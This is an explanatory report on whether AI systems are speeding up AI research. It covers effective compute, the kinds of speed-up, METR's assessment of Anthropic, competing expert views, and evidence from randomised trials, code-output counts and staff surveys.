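# Does AI speed up AI research, and how are institutions preparing for faster progress?

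## What AI research consists of, and what speeding it up means

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do a growing share of the work of making AI systems. "AI research" is short for AI research and development, so it includes engineering as well as science. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI*, based on an expert workshop in July 2025, that the leading companies were already using their own best models to help build better ones. By November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents (models that do long computer tasks on their own) were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

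Long before researchers used AI to speed up AI research, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Writers now usually call such a loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term in two senses. AISI reserves it for complete automation, with no human intervention, as does Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*. Others apply it to today's partial automation. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), for example, argues in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a crude form is already happening. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore just be using the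 term differently.

### How a laboratory makes a better model

AI research starts with an idea. A researcher might suspect that a change to the model's design would help it learn faster, or that a certain kind of training data does more harm than good. Laboratories have more ideas than they can test, so choosing among them is a large part of the job. The researcher then designs an experiment, which mostly means writing code, debugging it and putting together a dataset. The experiment runs on AI chips, usually with a small model because a large one would cost too much, and the researcher uses the results to come up with the next idea. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process similarly, into forming ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

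Small experiments take little compute, but they can give misleading results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes tests in which some improvements helped at every model size tried, while others made the smallest models worse and only caught up with the standard method as the models grew. A laboratory that tested its ideas only on tiny models would discard some good ones. Researchers cannot test some other ideas on a handful of chips at all. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of methods for spreading a training run across many processors. Testing such a method may take few calculations in total, but it still requires many processors.

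The methods that survive go into the main training run. In its first stage, pretraining, the model predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Large runs are spread over many machines and can go wrong partway through. Chan and colleagues note that the staff who monitor these runs rely on rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions.

The model next goes through further training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks whose results a program or another model can grade, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage needs many practice tasks. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, one company employee reported generating around a thousand such training environments with internal AI tools, far more than one person could have built by hand.

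The last stage is evaluation, in which the laboratory tests the model for useful skills, dangerous skills and faults in its behaviour. The weaknesses it finds add to the list of ideas for the next model.

Most of the leading companies split this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, choose experiments and interpret odd results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and look for efficiency gains. The two jobs overlap, but the distinction matters for automation because AI has so far been more useful for engineering. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remained well behind them in choosing what to aim for.

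### The inputs, and effective compute

The inputs to AI research are researchers' labour, experiment compute, training compute and data. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas before the main run, and training compute is what it uses to train the model itself. Both come from the same stock of chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that AI companies own many more chips than they needed for their headline models, and use the rest largely to develop the ideas behind those models.

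Labour and experiment compute depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running.

A successful idea is often a compute multiplier, a better method that gives the result of a larger amount of training compute. In Amodei's example, a twofold multiplier lets a company spend $5 million to reach a level of skill that used to cost $10 million. Amodei wrote in the same essay that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and rarely about 10. Companies seldom keep the savings, because a stronger model is worth so much to them that they spend the same amount or more to train a better one.

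Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers found so far. Suppose a company trains a new model with three times the computing power it used for the old one, and has found two improvements since then, with multipliers of 1.2 and 2. Its effective compute is now 3 × 1.2 × 2 = 7.2 times what it was. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 7.2 times the old computing power.

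The measure is useful because it puts gains from chips and ideas on one scale, but it is approximate. Two improvements may overlap and together give less than the product of their multipliers, and a multiplier measured on a small model may be larger or smaller on a big one. Companies commonly measure this kind of progress by the computing power needed to reach a fixed training loss (a fixed level of prediction error), which captures little of what the model gains in further training.

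Better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. In an analysis of how much algorithms' efficiency improved between 2012 and 2019, OpenAI observed that such gains speed up later research by letting researchers run more experiments for the same time and money. The results of AI research were therefore speeding up further research to some degree before any AI system took part in it.

### Faster tasks, faster researchers, faster progress

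"AI makes AI research ten times faster" can refer to any of three quantities, and public debate often switches between them. Task speed-up compares the time a single task took with AI to the time it would have taken without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher gets done in a given time with AI than without it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster models' capabilities improve than they did in some earlier period.

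The most striking speedups are on single tasks. Anthropic reports that when a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, work the company would have expected to take a person two to three days. But researchers do many things in a week, and AI does not speed them all up equally. A researcher who works forty hours a week might spend twenty of them on code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those twenty hours shrink to two, and the week's work takes twenty-two hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other twenty hours would remain, so the work would only be twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human review of code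 has already become a bottleneck because staff and their AI agents produce so much more code.

People also change what they do when part of their work becomes much easier. Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples from the evaluation group METR, where Kwa works, including a tool for charting how a project's tasks depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Nobody would have written these by hand, so AI may speed up such a job twentyfold even though the job may be worth very little. For the same reason, the amount of code produced is a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

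Even "uplift" has several meanings. In April 2026, after Anthropic published a staff survey about its Mythos Preview model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* showed how much they differ. A company might compare having its AI tools with having the same staff work four times as fast, or with having four times as many staff. The larger staff would help much less, because extra people can't divide up work in which each step depends on the one before. One could also ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, though this gives trivial tasks full weight. Another measure is the share of the work AI did. An AI that does nine tenths of the work has not necessarily made anyone ten times as productive, because people still spend time explaining the task and checking the result. Researcher uplift, as used here, is closest to the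 first comparison, in which the same people work faster at everything they do.

A limited supply of chips keeps researcher uplift from turning fully into progress speed-up. If researchers prepare twice as many experiments but the compute for experiments stays the same, half the experiments have to wait, or all of them have to run at a smaller scale. Researchers can make up some of the difference by choosing their experiments better. Progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on money, electricity and hardware deliveries that faster coding does not speed up. Redwood Research guessed that a staff working four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. A company can therefore have a tenfold gain on a task, a researcher uplift of less than twofold and a barely visible change in the pace of progress, all in the same month.

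Progress can be fast without speeding up. Models that improve by the same large amount every year have a progress speed-up of one. Any figure above one depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison.

### How much of a speed-up is due to AI

Progress can speed up without AI's help. A company may buy more chips, hire more people or happen to have more good ideas than usual. The AI-attributable speed-up is what remains after accounting for these other causes. If a company's models are improving twice as fast as before, and its extra chips alone would have made them improve one and a half times as fast, AI can be responsible for at most the rest.

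Anthropic's safety policy makes the same distinction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the change must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

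The second condition is much harder to judge, because nobody can observe the same company without its AI tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the acceleration it found there to AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Tadepalli disputes this attribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute to keep up with their experiments, and Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for those extra chips. Part of the disagreement is over how to classify the chips' effect, since someone who thinks the company bought them because of AI could count their effect as AI's.

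### Two yardsticks for capability

Determining whether AI progress has sped up requires a measure of capability that stays usable for several years. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, does not last that long. Early models fail nearly all of the tasks and later models solve nearly all of them, so the benchmark separates good models from better ones only for a while.

A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its makers use the models' benchmark scores to estimate together how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. Models can then be compared even if they took different benchmarks, much as chess ratings can rank two players who have never met. On a chart of index scores against dates, the slope is the pace of progress, and a progress speed-up of two means that the line has become twice as steep.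 Unlike hours or dollars, index points have no natural unit, so the speed-up figure is valid only if ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten near the bottom.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which developed the measure, estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks and then tests which ones a model can do. A model with a twelve-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours, though it may need far less time itself. The horizon was about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024 and twelve hours for one released two years later. Because horizons have grown so fast, people usually quote how long they take to double, and a shorter doubling time indicates a speed-up.

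The tasks are tidier than most real work. Toner and colleagues note that evaluations include very few "messy" tasks, those with vague instructions, a lot of background to absorb, other people to deal with and no clear test of success. Much of a research scientist's job is messy in this way, so a long time horizon is weaker evidence about research than about programming.

### Why the pace matters outside the laboratories

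Faster progress leaves less time to test each model. AISI warns that progress could become too fast for people to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. METR put the time horizon of Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more and said that this was already near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. If a new set of tests takes six months to build and progress doubles in speed, models will improve as much in that time as they used to in a year.

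Rule-making is slower still. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that haste may produce rules that are too broad or unenforceable. They also say rapid progress might push governments into useful action. Toner and colleagues note that if research accelerates, the models inside companies may get further ahead of the ones the public can use, so lawmakers and other outsiders would be preparing for systems that are already out of date.

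How well people can defend against misuse depends heavily on the order in which AI abilities arrive. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. Chan and colleagues think faster research could favour either side, but they worry that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. A head start can also create problems for defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, and within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Patching then became the bottleneck, because it depends on how quickly maintainers can write, check and install each repair.

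## Three views of what AI is doing to the pace of AI research

As of late 2026, people who follow AI closely hold roughly three views on whether it speeds up AI research. Some think AI already speeds up progress a good deal and that each gain will probably bring the next one sooner. Others think AI speeds up parts of the work, mainly coding, but that the slower parts limit overall progress. A third group thinks the public evidence can't support either conclusion. Much of the argument is about METR's 5 November assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025.

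### A large effect that will probably compound

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. AI speeds up researchers' labour but does not supply the chips they need for experiments. Cotra therefore argues that if the pace of progress has doubled, and AI is the main reason, AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by far more than two, perhaps by roughly ten. Anyone who makes the common objection that scarce chips keep AI from mattering much has to explain how the pace doubled despite the scarcity.

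The blogger Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, arguing that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. Current models can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot run a medium-sized internet business on their own, so Linch finds it surprising that they could speed up research so much. Linch concludes that AI research must be more like mathematics than like entrepreneurship. If that is right, compounding can begin before models have all-round human ability. Current models already give researchers a large boost, and Linch expects better ones to give a larger boost, so a doubled pace could become fourfold and then eightfold.

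Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also thinks outsiders underestimate the pace because they see only released models, and quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the acceleration is visible only when the companies' unreleased models are counted too.

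The research organisation Forethought also made a theoretical case before METR's assessment. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems that had taken over AI research could keep speeding it up without new chips. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to sustain that improvement, and concludes that the software probably improves faster. In Forethought's model, this means that the feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought lists the fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle to this outcome.

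Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026, supports the claim that AI is already having a large effect. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the lab's recent jump in capabilities and its faster releases, according to the Arabic version, Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. On the company's podcast ten days before the interview, Kavukcuoglu said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). But Kavukcuoglu said that a complete loop without people was still far off, and told the *Financial Times* that Google would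 not give up human oversight entirely. Neither account includes a forecast from Kavukcuoglu that the effect will compound.

Others in this camp do make forecasts, some for the coming year. Benjamin Todd, also quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but says the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Linch considers superhuman AI in 2027 increasingly plausible, and thinks it could come as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-time jump. If the effect compounds, models should improve clearly faster in 2027 than in 2026. If they only match the 2026 pace, the case for compounding will be much weaker, though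 AI may still have caused the 2026 speed-up.

### Faster coding in a process that other steps hold back

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in the October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the four models (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI was by then writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). On this view, AI can transform how a lab writes code without much changing how fast its models improve.

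This view draws partly on economics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on the tasks an economy does well than on those that are essential and hard to improve. Their argument resembles Amdahl's law in computing, under which the parts of a program that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole program can run. In AI research, the tasks that are hard to improve would be waiting for experiments to run, deciding what to try next and checking the results. A laboratory would therefore gain little from a model that codes twice as well unless the model also helped with those tasks.

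AI could help with the rest if it had good research judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues found little sign of that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from papers not yet published and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but were poor at noticing failed approaches and starting again.

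The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view of AI's effect on the world at large. They describe AI as a "normal technology" that will change the economy gradually, because people and organisations need time to put new abilities to use. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* summarises a conversation in which Cotra described a scenario where AI companies rapidly give their systems broad authority, up to the level of a team leader, and let them make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan replied that seeing this would be really strong evidence against his view and would substantially change his mind. No benchmark measures how much companies trust AI with such decisions. Kavukcuoglu's agents, which control some of the lab's computing power, are a small step towards this kind of authority, but it is hard to say how small because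 Google has not disclosed what share they control.

On this view, AI will write a growing share of the code in 2027, while models improve at about the rate expected from growth in chips, money and staff. Researchers would still choose most experiments, and the queues for chips and human review would get longer. The view would be hard to defend if a laboratory's models improved much faster than its extra computing power could explain.

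### Evidence too weak for either conclusion

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio first objects to the source of the evidence. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR published its finding. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is helping to build an even better one. Anthropic's redactions also prevented readers from checking the conclusion.

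Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Salvaggio therefore goes too far in describing it as "commissioned by Anthropic". But the complaint about secrecy does not depend on who paid. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material fits that description. METR, which had full access, wrote that much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

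The same suspicion applies to Google DeepMind. In October, its parent company, Alphabet, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. A month later, Kavukcuoglu told a financial newspaper that AI was helping to improve Google's models. Companies can also have reasons to play down a speed-up, since it may alarm regulators or trigger their own safety commitments. Their interests therefore make their statements less reliable, without showing whether those statements overstate or understate the speed-up.

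Salvaggio also objects to the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, which works because a program can judge the answers in place of a person. No such program exists for much of research, such as deciding whether a question is worth asking. People still choose the tasks and decide what counts as better, and Salvaggio thinks the term obscures this. Many copies of one model working without outside direction may also keep returning to the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to the feedback from a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker.

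These points concern both what AI can do and the evidence, and they bring Salvaggio close to the people who stress bottlenecks. But they also support a narrower claim that if training and testing both favour checkable tasks, rising scores are weak evidence about the other abilities that research requires.

The essayist Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that existing measures can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so no one can use them to measure the rate of progress. Lewis was writing in August, before METR's assessment came out. The argument counts equally against both sides, because it implies that an index cannot establish either that Anthropic's progress has doubled or that Google DeepMind's has been steady.

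The companies have recently begun to publish their records of pretraining loss, the error their models make when predicting text. OpenAI released its record in November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) acknowledged in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. Prediction error has a definite unit, unlike a capability index, but Lewis points out that nobody knows how a given drop in error affects a model's abilities.

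Neither Salvaggio nor Lewis predicts how fast AI will improve in 2027, but their arguments imply that the debate will continue much as it is, with new figures that appear to show acceleration on one scale and steady progress on another. Fuller disclosure would address Salvaggio's complaint about secrecy but not Lewis's complaint about units. Some who expect compounding also want disclosure. Linch wants the government to compel Anthropic to release what it redacted, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full assessment.

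### Who has changed position

Several people who study AI progress professionally now think it has accelerated more than they expected. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's result, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's internal data. Outsiders who have since adopted METR's view are relying partly on its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

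Anthropic's public position has also moved, bringing it closer to the company's earlier private estimate. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

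Google DeepMind's two statements, made about six weeks apart, may be compatible, although the second looks like a reversal of the first. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after the October report, so Kavukcuoglu had newer results to go on. The report was also about whether progress had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where recent gains came from. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory could owe much of its progress to AI and still move no faster than before, because without AI it would have slowed down.

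Kavukcuoglu gave AI only part of the credit. In the same interview, he said that nothing had changed overnight and that investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier were gradually producing results. The October report similarly attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. The published accounts paraphrase his remarks on self-improvement and give no figure for its contribution. The interview is good evidence that the lab's chief now thinks AI's help is important, but it adds no new measurement of the pace of research.

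### Five questions on which the views part

1. How much faster do people work with AI? Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. People who stress bottlenecks suspect that such figures mostly reflect coding, and sceptics of the evidence distrust self-reports from inside a company.

2. How does faster work convert into faster progress? Cotra and the people who stress bottlenecks agree that much of the gain gets lost along the way. Cotra starts from the doubling and infers that researchers must be working far faster, while the others start from the bottlenecks and expect little change in the overall pace.

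3. Has progress sped up, and if so, why? In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be the same gain that OpenAI's models showed in 2024, arriving a year late. In that case progress at Anthropic really did speed up, but AI's help with research need not be the reason.

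4. Can AI do the research itself? If people must go on choosing the questions and recognising the dead ends, they will limit the pace however good the engineering becomes.

5. Does the effect compound? Someone could accept that AI doubled the pace in 2026 and still expect it to stay at the new level. For the pace to keep rising, each generation of models has to add more to research than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away.

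## How much faster researchers and engineers work with AI

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up is a randomised trial, in which people are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. With enough tasks, any consistent difference in completion time should be due to AI. METR ran such a trial with software developers in early 2025. The participants did not work at AI companies, but writing and fixing code is a large part of AI research, so the results are relevant to its engineering side.

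### METR's trial of 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks. The developers worked on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

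The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. They worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed but thought they were working at 1.25 times. Outside economists and machine-learning specialists were even further off, with both groups forecasting time savings of almost 40%. The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, so their misjudgment was specific to AI.

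Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions for the model, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. After years on a project, they had a lot of unwritten knowledge about it that the models lacked.

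Each developer in METR's trial defined the tasks before the coin flip, so the trial could measure the time needed for a fixed piece of work. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed tasks instead. Counting lines would have shown a gain in METR's trial, even though developers took longer with AI, because they wrote 47% more lines of code when using it, relative to the time they had expected the work to take.

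The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The confidence interval was wide (2% to 39% more time), and today's models are far stronger. It is also hard for AI to speed up experienced people working on large projects they know well, and Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might help a good deal with new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because most later estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers rely on people's own reports.

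### Why the method broke down

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers (about 1.22 times normal speed) and by 4% for the new recruits (about 1.04 times). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considered its own data very weak evidence of how much.

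The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most, and METR concluded that its estimates of the speedup were likely to be too low.

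Time had also become harder to measure. Some developers set an agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to assign to each. Others said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the "same" task did not always produce the same work. These problems will probably get worse as models improve, because working by hand will seem slower and more tedious by comparison.

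However, refusing to work without AI does not prove that it speeds people up much. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, and some said working with AI took less effort. People may give up money to keep a tool that makes their work more pleasant, whether or not it makes them much faster.

### Counts of code, agents and experiments

AI companies can count what their staff produce without asking anyone to give up AI, which avoids the selection problem. But these counts have no comparison group, and more output does not necessarily mean more progress.

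Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The 80% figure is conservative even for merged code, because the company's software misses some of what Claude wrote and the remainder includes files that other programs generated.

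The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up researchers. AI writes most of Google's production code, yet Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. The same caution applies to a broader figure from Anthropic, which said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

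The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is more informative because it measures output per person. The rate was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one possible reason for the rise. But it acknowledges that the count almost certainly still overstates the gain in productivity.

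AI tends to write wordier code, which may account for part of Anthropic's eightfold rise in output per person. Kwa used data from METR's 2025 trial to estimate that developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. At the middle estimate of 1.83, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4. The estimate comes from only ten developers using much older models, so the right correction for 2026 could be larger or smaller. Kwa doubts the correction exceeds two, because output per person continued to rise steeply after AI was writing most of the code.

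People also use AI to write code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes made its system more reliable but did not save four years of an engineer's time. Kwa adds that writing code with AI can be fun, and researchers may do more of it than their projects need.

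Poor code can also inflate the count if someone has to repair it later. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Counting only merged code helps, because it leaves out changes that reviewers rejected. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

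Code output is also growing outside AI companies. Anthropic points out that GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, received about a billion code submissions in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. It seems very unlikely that the production of useful software is growing as fast.

These biases all make AI look more helpful than it is, but code counts also leave out any help AI gives with other work, such as interpreting results or finding out why a training run failed. After weighing these problems, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

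OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) focuses on how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. These figures measure what goes into the research. An agent can spend a whole day on an approach that fails, so three agent-days are not equivalent to three more days of a researcher's work.

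OpenAI also reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without better tools, so the increase probably overstates the agents' contribution.

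People still had to guide much of the agents' work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also reported, less prominently, that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI could tell, the requests had not moved to another channel staffed by people. This drop may be better evidence of time saved than OpenAI's more prominent figures, because wordy code or trivial projects cannot easily explain it. Attendance also fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers seem to be getting answers from agents, which also saves time for the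 colleagues who used to help them. But the decline does not show how much time anyone saved, and OpenAI did not convert any of its measures into an estimate of researcher uplift.

### What people say about their own work

Surveys are cheap and can cover kinds of work that aren't logged, but respondents have to imagine how the same months would have gone without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026. To measure speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, such as how much longer it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

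METR expected this gap, because AI changes which tasks people do. In its example, someone spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. The other 90% of the week goes at the usual speed, but the week as a whole appears to have gone 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters, the person has produced little more of value than in a normal week. Researcher uplift is about useful work, so the questions about value come closer to measuring it.

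Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. METR looked closely at seven people who had answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

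METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial and discounted their own impressions. Respondents also seem to have found the questions difficult. METR had worded two questions so that the answers should roughly agree, but the answers differed noticeably.

Looking back, the median survey respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in the trial felt a similar speedup of 1.25 times around then, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The survey respondents may have gained more than these developers, who were a narrower group working on unusually difficult projects. But the similarity is a reason to be cautious about the survey's figure of 2 for March 2026, which comes from the same question.

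Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The blogger wunan (*wunan's shortform*) quotes a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, in which heavy AI users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Anthropic's early surveys were small, with fewer than 20 respondents each for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on such a survey in its February risk report.

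The March 2026 poll was larger, with 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded much of the work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question and METR had shown that developers overestimate their gains.

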